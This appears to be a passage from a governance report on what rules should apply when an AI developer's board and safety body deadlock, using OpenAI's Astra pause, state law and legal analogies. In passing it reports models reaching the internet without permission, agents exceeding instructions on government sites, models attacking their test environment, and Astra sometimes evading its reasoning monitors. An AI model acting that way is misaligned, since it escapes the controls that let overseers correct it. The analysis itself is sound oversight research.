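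Anthropic now calls specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future levels of AI ability. Its policy instead describes the arguments that a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This general wording should last longer, which is useful if a deadlock may keep the policy in force for years, but it also leaves more to argue about when the company applies it. Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment looks like. A board and a safety body could therefore accept the text and still deadlock over whether a particular argument satisfies it.

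### What California and New York add

California prohibits large AI developers from ignoring their own published safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Both states let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, supports this kind of law as a starting point because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

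In September 2025, California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 1, 2026. A large developer must write, publish, implement and "comply with" a framework for catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

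The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes duties nearly identical to California's. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The original penalties were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Both laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

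Even so, these laws strengthen the old policy during a deadlock. The company must keep following the published framework, so executives cannot quietly act as if the board's draft had passed. If the framework requires both bodies to consent to changes, a board that amended it alone would arguably violate it. State officials could then enforce the safety body's veto, which otherwise depends on the board following its own rules. The safety body could not bring such a case itself under the New York act, which gives private parties no right to sue.

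Neither law specifies who inside the company must approve a change. If the board can amend the framework alone, it can replace the old text and publish its reasons within a month, and nobody else has to accept them. The yearly review won't necessarily end a deadlock, because the company only has to update its framework "as appropriate".

The laws also put some limit on what a developer can leave out of its framework. Both require the framework to address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. California requires it to cover how the developer "approaches" such risks, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles them. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and from models that evade their developer's control. A framework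 that omitted these risks would be hard to defend, but a vague paragraph about them might be enough, at least in California.

A developer may also have more than one safety policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so the "comply with" clause may not bind it to promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But both states prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which would limit its ability to claim it was following a policy it had abandoned. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to make fewer specific promises in the document the law covers.

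Congress could remove these protections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block models. That power would be a strong safeguard against a dangerous model, but it would not by itself require a company to keep following its old policy while its board and safety body argued over a new one.

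## The case for pausing until the bodies agree

A pause default covers the gap an old policy can leave when a new kind of model arrives. Until the approving bodies agree on rules for the model, the engineer cannot start her job, and no one else can use the model for research. A board that rejects every draft no longer gets a year of unmonitored use, because each rejection extends the pause.

Supporters of a pause argue that a company least understands the risks of a model that has no agreed rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a model, which was trained for long-running tasks. Staff had limited use of it, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

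The same episode also counts against pausing too early. Staff discovered the failures by using the model, and OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which means giving people access in stages and learning from each stage. A rule barring all use from the start would have protected staff from the failures, but it would also have prevented staff from learning about them.

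Delay is also easier to undo than some of the harms at stake. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that waits two months to use a harmless model loses two months of use, but if it goes ahead and is wrong about a danger of that size, changing its policy afterwards will not repair the damage.

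But waiting can also do lasting harm. While OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it released in September 2026, the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws, which the company then began reporting to the software's maintainers. If a company keeps such a model switched off, an attacker may find the flaws first. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest when the model itself would create the danger, and weaker when the model would mostly help people defend against dangers they already face.

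A pause also gives the side that wants to proceed a reason to negotiate. On the strictness scale, a full pause is a 10. The board prefers 3, so the pause is seven units from what it wants, compared with three under the old policy, which left the model at 0. The safety body prefers 7, so it too would rather have any rule between 4 and 10 than keep the pause. How much each side concedes depends a good deal on which one writes the offer.

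### Stopping training, internal use or release

A pause on release is usually the least disruptive kind of pause for researchers, who can keep using the model. It costs the company sales, and it keeps the model away from customers who might misuse it. It does not stop a thief from stealing the model's weights, or the model from misbehaving inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face started in an internal test at OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the model involved as unreleased, so a pause on release would not have prevented it.

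The engineer's job falls under internal use. Stopping internal use removes the risk that a model with access to the company's code and passwords will leak or sabotage them during ordinary work. It also slows research, and slows it more as staff come to depend on their models.

A model can do dangerous things while it is still in training. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often with tools that let it run code or browse the web, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Not For Private Gain reports that models in training at OpenAI had found a way to reach the internet without permission about two months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A pause in training prevents this kind of behaviour and stops the model from gaining new abilities. It also delays every later model that builds on the run, and probably sets a company back more than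 any other kind of pause. Staff can usually resume from a saved copy, so the company mostly loses time.

Tests complicate a pause because they require running the model. If staff cannot test it, neither approving body will learn anything that might change its mind, and the pause could last indefinitely. But exempting tests is also dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The obvious compromise is to let testing continue in stricter isolation, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra.

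### Astra and the "halt further development" clause

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest test so far of a written pause default. The company's framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could pose a new kind of threat, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

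OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the current framework in April 2025. It had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. Like the engineer's case, the clause deals with a new ability that has no rules for it. But OpenAI wrote the clause for a company that was not ready, and it does not mention approving bodies that disagree.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

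OpenAI began slowing down before it concluded that Astra might qualify. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

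On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the controls could continue.

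OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 18. The two-week pause had ended, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. The company's largest planned RL run also remained on hold while researchers did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI now required automated monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The rules for responding to alerts make pausing the default on a small scale. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

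OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical, its first model at that level, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

### How much of the pause came from the clause

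News reports conflated the Hugging Face incident with the Astra finding, and OpenAI sometimes did too. Readers can roughly separate the two using OpenAI's own posts.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | The incident |
| RL training on the latest models meant for deployment | For two weeks | Strengthening its training systems after the incident |
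| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | From August 7 | Possible Critical ability |
| The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Higher safety and security requirements for training |

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first training pause to July. The clause cannot have caused that pause, which began before OpenAI had its finding about Astra. It better explains the August 7 restrictions, which Axios described as a slowdown that the framework required. In its announcement that day, OpenAI relied on the framework's definition of Critical but did not mention the duty to halt. The delay to the large run probably had both causes, since the company cited both developments when explaining the slowdown.

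OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may be true of the safeguards, but the company still tied the two-week pause to the attack in its September post.

The company paused again in September, apparently without relying on the clause. Condon reports that it stopped training its latest models within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) links the pause to experimental models that had got around a block on internet access, and says training resumed on October 1. The public learned of the restart about three weeks later, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training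 after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's announcement. OpenAI's leaders were evidently willing to stop work after an alarming incident even without a written rule requiring it, which makes it harder to know what the written rule added in August.

### Did the default work?

On a favorable reading, the default worked. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of a model it badly wanted to sell while it strengthened the safeguards. In the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

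The extra weeks also produced better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test could no longer measure its ability. OpenAI's researchers built a new one from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. By September the company had replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding, which is the sort of progress supporters of a pause hope for.

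It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research efforts, including changes to its earliest training data, and these must have begun well before August. The isolation and monitoring are easier to credit to the pause, because the company introduced them while the work was on hold.

A more sceptical reading is that the default was narrow. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model, but then halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. The wording could allow this, because the clause applies until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, which requires less than building them. OpenAI published a list of controls on the same day it announced the possible Critical finding. A defender of the company could therefore argue that the halt ended almost immediately, and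 that everything OpenAI held back afterwards went beyond its promise.

The order of events also supports the sceptics. On September 1, four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards sufficient. On a strict reading, the company never had a model that it had both found to be Critical and judged to lack adequate safeguards. In August it did act on the mere possibility that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But a rule that depends on a finding is weak if the people responsible are reluctant to make that finding.

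Those people worked for OpenAI, and its leadership had the final word on the safeguards, subject to any approval right the Safety and Security Committee had. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the decision against. *Not For Private Gain* complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". An earlier critique of the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

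One of the safeguards had a known weakness at release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this and also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Releasing the model may have been right. But a separate safety body could reasonably have wanted a few more weeks, and the clause did not allow for them.

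Nobody has reported that OpenAI's leadership, its safety committee or any other approving bodies deadlocked over Astra. The case is evidence about how a developer behaves when its rules don't cover a situation, but only indirect evidence about how two bodies would behave during a pause. The biggest difference is that OpenAI's leadership could end the halt by accepting the company's own safeguards. Under a true pause default, those who wanted to proceed could not end the pause until both bodies accepted the safeguards.

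OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the clause since, despite promising in August to update the framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and the company was still working on a framework to make this official. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. That division would suit a pause default well because a company could stop one stage without stopping the others. But the post is an overview of the company's practices, and the April 2025 text still seems to be the latest version of the framework.

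The documentation proposal would change the default. Under the 2025 clause, work continues until the company finds a Critical ability, so it also continues if the company misses or delays that finding. If staff needed an adequate safety document before continuing a run, work would stop if no one made a decision. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", so the proposal is still some way from becoming a rule.

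### Europe's rule on unacceptable risk

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains a broader pause rule. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control.

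A company that signs the chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a margin for error. It agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must add safeguards and then reassess the risks before proceeding. It may also have to keep the model off the market, restrict it, or withdraw it from customers.

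The European rule covers all three stages that a pause can stop, and it applies whether or not a model has reached a particular threshold. It also places the burden on the company to reach a favorable decision, which makes it closer to OpenAI's documentation proposal than to the 2025 clause. Its familiar weakness is that the company applies criteria it wrote itself. The code does not require a second body's consent or specify what happens when a board and a safety committee disagree.

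A developer could still use the rule to turn a deadlock into a pause. Suppose its internal procedures required both bodies to agree that a model's risks were acceptable. If either refused, the company would lack the determination it needs. The code does not require this procedure, and a company that wanted to avoid pauses could let its chief executive decide alone.

How easily officials can enforce a company's safety promise can depend on which document contains it. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and an older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further than the law requires. Not For Private Gain found that the promise to stop developing Critical models appears only in the older document, and that the newer one largely covers models deployed externally. California officials would therefore have difficulty treating a breach of that promise alone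 as a failure to follow OpenAI's legal compliance framework. The European rule on acceptable risk would still apply to development.

### What a pause costs, and who can exploit it

The most common objection to pausing is that rivals will carry on, which is the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its own pledge to pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, a summary of a November post by the company, reports that OpenAI also said its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and warned that a developer holding back alone can fall behind.

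A short pause on one model seems bearable. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI still called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But a deadlock could last much longer than 27 days, and a board could not know at the start how long it would last. The objection therefore applies mostly to pauses without a clear way to end them.

A developer can also write an exception into the rule for when a rival releases a dangerous system. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This would be a sensible exception to a pause default, but the two bodies could deadlock again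 over whether the conditions hold, so the developer would have to decide in advance who settles that.

The more ambitious reply is to have everyone pause under the same rules. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. In September Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, suggested that a joint plan might come soon, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). At the end of November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The company has not yet specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it. President Trump has ruled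 out "putting on brakes". For now, a board that worries about rivals cannot assume that they will pause too.

A pause can also slow safety research, which often needs the newest model. OpenAI learned that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors only because researchers ran the model and told it to try. If the company had shut down everything, it would have released or shelved the model without knowing this. OpenAI addressed this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so that it could resume before other research. A default pause could give safety work the same priority.

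The exemption needs a careful definition, because much ordinary research can pass for safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. If the board's own staff decide what qualifies, the pause may end up covering very little. One solution is to allow exempt work only in isolated systems and for purposes that both bodies approved before they disagreed.

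The safety body can abuse a pause by holding out. With the default at 10, a safety body that prefers 7 gains from any compromise stricter than 4. One that prefers 9 will accept only rules between 8 and 10, and one that wants the model never to run will accept nothing. Because the board bears most of the commercial cost of waiting, it may give way on the disputed rule or on something unrelated. This is the same hostage-taking that supporters of a final-word rule object to, with the safety body in the stronger position.

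Making the pause milder does not necessarily help. Suppose a milder pause, at 7, stops release and ordinary internal use but allows isolated testing. It burdens the company less than a full stop, but 7 is exactly what the safety body wants, so that body would have no reason to give it up, and the default would be inside the gridlock range. A full pause at 10 is harder on everyone, so even the safety body has something to gain by ending it.

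When the dispute is about evidence, allowing tests during the pause can still expose a hold-out. In the engineer's case, the safety body asked for two months of outside testing before anyone used the model. If the pause lets the testers start at once, the safety body will have what it asked for after two months. Unless the testers found something alarming, a further refusal would suggest that the body had wanted a longer halt all along.

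## The case for applying the stricter of two proposals

Under a stricter-of-two rule, each approving body drafts the policy it wants, and the company follows the more demanding draft until the two agree. The engineer waits two months for the outside testers and can then start her job, even if the board and the safety body are still arguing.

The interim rule is whichever draft is higher on the strictness scale. If the board's draft is at 3 and the safety body's is at 7, the rule is set at 7. If the board raised its draft to 8, the rule would rise to 8 even if the safety body objected. If the board cut its draft to 1, the rule would stay at 7. Either body can therefore tighten the policy alone, but neither can loosen it below the level of the other's draft.

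A developer can add the old policy, *q*, as a third candidate, so that the largest of the three numbers applies. This makes no difference to the engineer, since the old policy has no rule for her model and is close to 0, but it matters when the old policy is strict. Suppose the old policy is at 9 and both bodies propose laxer drafts, at 3 and 7. The rule drops to 7 at once if only the drafts count, but if the old policy counts too, it stays at 9 until both bodies agree on a replacement.

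Including the old policy also protects a body that has rejected a draft without writing its own, because the other body's draft would otherwise be the only candidate. That could matter at OpenAI, where Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Safety and Security Committee has dedicated staff. Without them, the committee might struggle to write a detailed rule at short notice. The drawback is that a rule both bodies consider too strict, or a test both consider outdated, stays in force until they agree on a replacement.

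### New rules without a standstill

Under a stricter-of-two rule, a board cannot leave a new model unregulated by rejecting the safety body's draft, because that draft applies anyway. A full pause also prevents this, but the stricter-of-two rule lets work continue under a new policy that at least one body considers adequate.

Applying the stricter proposal, like a pause, tends to err on the side of caution, though that is less of an advantage when the model would mostly help people defend against existing dangers. The argument also assumes that each body proposes the policy it actually wants. A safety body could turn the rule into a pause by proposing a ban on all use, and whether this benefits the safety body depends on what the board would concede to end the pause.

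American research institutions already divide authority in a similar way. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. Under *Review by institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital's officials can reject a study that its IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that the IRB has not, so a study needs the approval of both to begin. The precedent is close because the officials and the IRB work within the same institution, but they decide on individual studies and do not write rival policies.

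OpenAI has part of such a rule. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the company's promises about its restructuring, confirms that the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore be stricter than the company's framework, but the clause does not let it waive a safeguard that the framework requires. OpenAI's nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, so it cannot quietly remove this power during a dispute. However, the power applies only to particular models and systems, and the clause does not let the committee add a general rule to the framework.

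### Laws under which the stricter standard wins

Many environmental laws apply the stricter of two limits. Under the Clean Air Act, states can set their own limits on air pollution, but where certain federal limits apply, the state's limit cannot be "less stringent" (*42 USC 7416*, with exceptions for vehicles). A factory has to meet both limits, so the stricter one determines how much it can emit. Either government can tighten the rules on its own, but neither can let the factory emit more than the other's limit allows.

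Under minimum harmonisation, the European Union sets a standard that every member state must meet and lets each state go further. The treaty article that allows this for the environment lets states keep existing stricter measures and introduce new ones (European Union, 2012).

A dispute over a wind farm shows how the European rule works. A company wanted to build the wind farm in a national park in Puglia, in southern Italy, on land that was part of the EU's network of protected habitats. EU law required an assessment of any project likely to have a significant effect on such a site. Puglia went further and banned new commercial turbines on all of these sites, without assessing each project. In *Azienda Agro-Zootecnica Franchini Sarl, Eolica di Altamura Srl v Regione Puglia* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the ban as a stricter measure because it had the same aim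 as the EU's habitat rules. Italy did not need the European Commission's consent, and failing to notify the Commission would not in itself make the ban unlawful. The ban had to be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the judges left the Italian court to decide whether it was.

A company's two approving bodies differ from two governments in several ways. A state's stricter limit applies only within that state, whereas a safety body's stricter rule applies to the whole company. State lawmakers also answer to voters who bear much of the cost, while the safety body leaves the board to fund its rule. Governments usually hold hearings before they adopt a standard, and courts can settle disputes over which standard is stricter. The safety body's draft might be only a week old, and staff would have to follow it the day after a deadlock.

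### When neither draft is stricter

On a single scale, one draft is always at least as strict as the other. But real policies have many requirements, and each body may be stricter on some of them. For example, both drafts for a new model might set a security level, a number of days of testing before use, and a level of access restrictions, with higher numbers being stricter.

| Requirement | Board's draft | Safety body's draft | Higher figure |
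|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Days of testing | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Limits on access | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The board's draft is stricter on security and the safety body's is stricter on testing and access, so neither is stricter overall. If the board had proposed security level 2, the safety body's draft would have been at least as strict on every line, and the rule would have been easy to apply.

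Taking the higher figure on each line gives 3, 30 and 3. This is the least strict package that still meets every requirement in both drafts, but nobody proposed it or tested whether its parts work together. The safety body may have chosen security level 2 so that outside testers could connect from their own offices. The board may have offered level 3 because it expected only ten days of testing by its own staff. Under the combined package, the outside testers might have to work on isolated machines at the company and get much less done in their 30 days. Both bodies could prefer either original draft to this package.

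The engineer's case contains a milder version of the problem. For the first two months, the safety body's draft is clearly stricter, since nobody can use the model. After that, the board's draft may be stricter, because it requires a monitoring team to read a sample of the model's work every week. Combining the drafts gives a two-month wait followed by weekly sampling, which is workable because the two requirements don't conflict.

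When each of two drafts is stricter than the other in some respects, a developer can compare them item by item, compare their overall estimated risk, or let a named assessor decide.

American health-privacy law compares state and federal rules provision by provision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preemption of State Law* lists six criteria, any one of which can make a state's provision "more stringent" than the federal one. They include tighter limits on disclosure, longer record-keeping and greater access for patients to their own records. The stricter state provision stays in force even if it conflicts with the federal rule. The US health department's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state law that lets patients inspect their records sooner.

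Applying the stricter proposal on each point is quick and requires no estimate of the overall risk. But it produces an untested combination of rules, which is also likely to be the most burdensome option. Congress faced this problem with car emissions. Before 1977, California could set its own emission standards only if each was at least as strict as the corresponding federal standard. As the D.C. Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979) recounts, California considered nitrogen oxides a greater threat to health than carbon monoxide. Congress recognised that carmakers might have technical difficulty meeting both California's preferred limit on nitrogen oxides and the federal limit on carbon monoxide.

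In 1977, Congress switched to comparing whole packages of standards. California's standards now only have to be as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so the state could tighten its limit on nitrogen oxides and relax the one on carbon monoxide. Other states can adopt California's standards, but only unchanged, which keeps them from assembling a mixture that nobody designed.

The new method made it harder for carmakers to sell the same car nationwide. Cars built for California had always met the federal standards too, so manufacturers could sell them in every state. Under the 1977 law, a California car might exceed the federal limit on carbon monoxide, and the D.C. Circuit held that Ford could not sell such cars in states that kept the federal rules. Ford had submitted data to show that the California cars would be cheaper and use less gasoline, but the judges considered this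 irrelevant to what Congress had decided. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it had promised its customers security level 3 and the safety body's package, with level 2, was judged the stricter one.

Comparing packages also requires estimating how much protection each one gives. American states can run their own workplace-safety programs in place of the one run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), if theirs are at least as effective. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective* (2011) found that, after nearly 40 years and $2.4 billion in grants, OSHA had no method for telling whether state programs met this standard. OSHA judged individual states largely by activities such as inspections and penalties. It had not measured the effect of its own program either, so it had no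 baseline for comparison. Congress's auditors had pointed out many of the same problems in 1988.

The undefined standard gave states an easy defense. OSHA once threatened to take over Arizona's oversight of the construction industry because it considered the state's new fall-protection rules too weak. According to Safety+Health's *What is 'at least as effective'?*, Arizona replied that OSHA had never defined "at least as effective." Comparing safety rules would be harder for an AI developer than for OSHA, which could at least consult records of thousands of workplace deaths a year. The developer would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. Two bodies that disagree about how dangerous a model is will probably disagree about those estimates too.

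The remaining option is to name an assessor to decide which draft is stricter. Without one, the people who have to follow the rules must work it out. For example, in an archived answer to the public, HHS declined to determine whether particular state privacy laws are more stringent than the federal rule. Hospitals can consult lawyers, but the engineer's manager could hardly be expected to choose between rival drafts from the board and the safety body.

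An assessor with unlimited discretion would in effect choose the policy, and the developer would again face a final-word rule, only with a different body in charge. Congress limited this danger for California's vehicle emission standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must accept the state's finding that its standards are protective enough unless that finding is "arbitrary and capricious". The EPA can still refuse to allow the standards on a few other grounds, such as finding that California does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

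Even with these limits, the assessor's decisions have shifted. In *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2008), the EPA refused California permission, known as a waiver, for its greenhouse-gas standards. The agency granted a waiver for a later clean-car program in 2013, then reconsidered it, and in 2022 concluded that the reconsideration had been improper. These reversals are a small part of the record, since the EPA has granted California more than 75 waivers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

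Opponents of California's standards have also tried to bypass the assessor. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking three waivers, including one for rules that would phase out sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"*). A year later the EPA sent Congress four more waivers for possible repeal, and in September a judge blocked the attempt (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). A safety body that relied on an assessor would need to know that the board could not replace the assessor or bypass its decision.

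Comparing the proposals item by item seems the most practical method for an AI developer, provided that someone checks the combined policy before staff have to follow it. An assessor who only did this check would have much less power than one who chose between the drafts. The developer would also need a rule for which policy applies during the days or weeks the check takes. When a state applies for certain exemptions from federal health-privacy law, for example, the federal standard stays in effect until the health secretary decides.

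### When a stricter rule adds risk

A stricter numerical requirement is not always safer. Suppose attackers discover how to make a model reveal customers' passwords, and staff write a fix in a day. If the stricter draft requires 30 days of testing before any new version goes into use, the vulnerable version stays in service for another month. An exemption for urgent security fixes would solve the problem. But it would also loosen the testing requirement, so both bodies would have to consent to it if the stricter proposal applies by default, and it is much better to write the exemption before they disagree.

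Tight limits on access can backfire too. If only a few named employees can use a model, outside researchers cannot look for faults those employees have missed. The health-privacy rules address a similar problem in their definition of "more stringent", under which a state's limit on disclosing medical records does not qualify if it withholds them from the patient or from federal officials checking compliance. A developer could likewise provide that a limit on access never counts as stricter if it excludes outside testers or auditors.

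Puglia's ban on wind turbines protected birds but worked against the EU's goal of more renewable energy. The Court of Justice of the European Union thought the ban was too limited to jeopardise that goal, because it covered only new turbines on protected sites and exempted small ones that produced power for their owners' use. Judges can weigh such side effects when someone brings a case, but the Puglia case took years to resolve, and a company with a vulnerable model needs an answer the same day.

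### The board's veto over new burdens

A stricter-of-two rule lets the safety body impose a new restriction by putting it in a draft and refusing to compromise, whereas the board could refuse any new restriction if both bodies had to consent. If the safety body usually wants the stricter policy, it has nearly final say, while the board has to bear the consequences. The arrangement is supposed to be temporary, but it could last for years unless the developer sets an end date.

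Supporters can reply that the board can still veto a loosening of the rules and has lost only the power to leave a new model without any. Neither body chose to have no rules in the engineer's case, since even the board wanted a monitoring team to read samples of the model's work. The objection also has less force at OpenAI. Under the company's agreement with the California Attorney General, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission.

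The reply is convincing for models that the old policy does not cover, but much less so where the policy already has adequate rules. If the policy has workable safeguards against biological weapons, for example, it is hard to see why a safety body should be able to double the required testing without the board's consent. A developer could therefore apply the stricter draft only to gaps in the old policy.

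A default to the stricter proposal could also include two conditions borrowed from European law. The interim rule would have to serve the same purpose as the policy it adds to, which would make it harder for the safety body to impose a restriction just to win a concession on something unrelated. It would also have to be the least burdensome measure that would work, so the board could challenge a two-month wait by showing that three weeks of testing would find the same faults. Someone would have to hear that challenge, and the engineer would presumably have to wait until it was decided.

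## How each default changes what the bodies agree to

A default can matter even if it never takes effect, because a body compares an offer with what it would get by refusing. If the default is a pause, a board may accept a rule that it would reject if the old policy stayed in force. But a strict default can also produce a surprisingly lax agreement.

### One offer and a fallback

The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from research on school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback that the law fixed in advance, such as no money or last year's budget. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the voters will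 accept.

Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $1,000 per student and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If a "no" vote would leave the schools with $800 per student, she will accept anything up to $1,200, so the superintendent asks for $1,200. If a "no" vote would leave them with nothing, she will accept anything up to $2,000, so the superintendent asks for $2,000. Her preferred budget is the same in both cases, but the worse fallback raises spending by $800 per student.

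A superintendent can threaten to close the schools, and Romer and Rosenthal write that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Most voters may therefore be better off if the superintendent can collect some taxes without asking them. The schools then have some money whatever happens, so the superintendent can no longer make that threat.

Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in bad shape. But if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. Similarly, how strict the rules for a new model should be doesn't depend on what happens if two committees fail to agree, yet that default can greatly change how strict the rules they agree to are.

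A proposer may also have a preferred budget that it doesn't want to exceed. Romer and Rosenthal find that this hardly changes the model. The proposer asks for its preferred amount if the voters will accept it, and otherwise proposes the closest amount they will accept. A board that wants a rule at 3 on the strictness scale is this kind of proposer.

### The same dispute under each default

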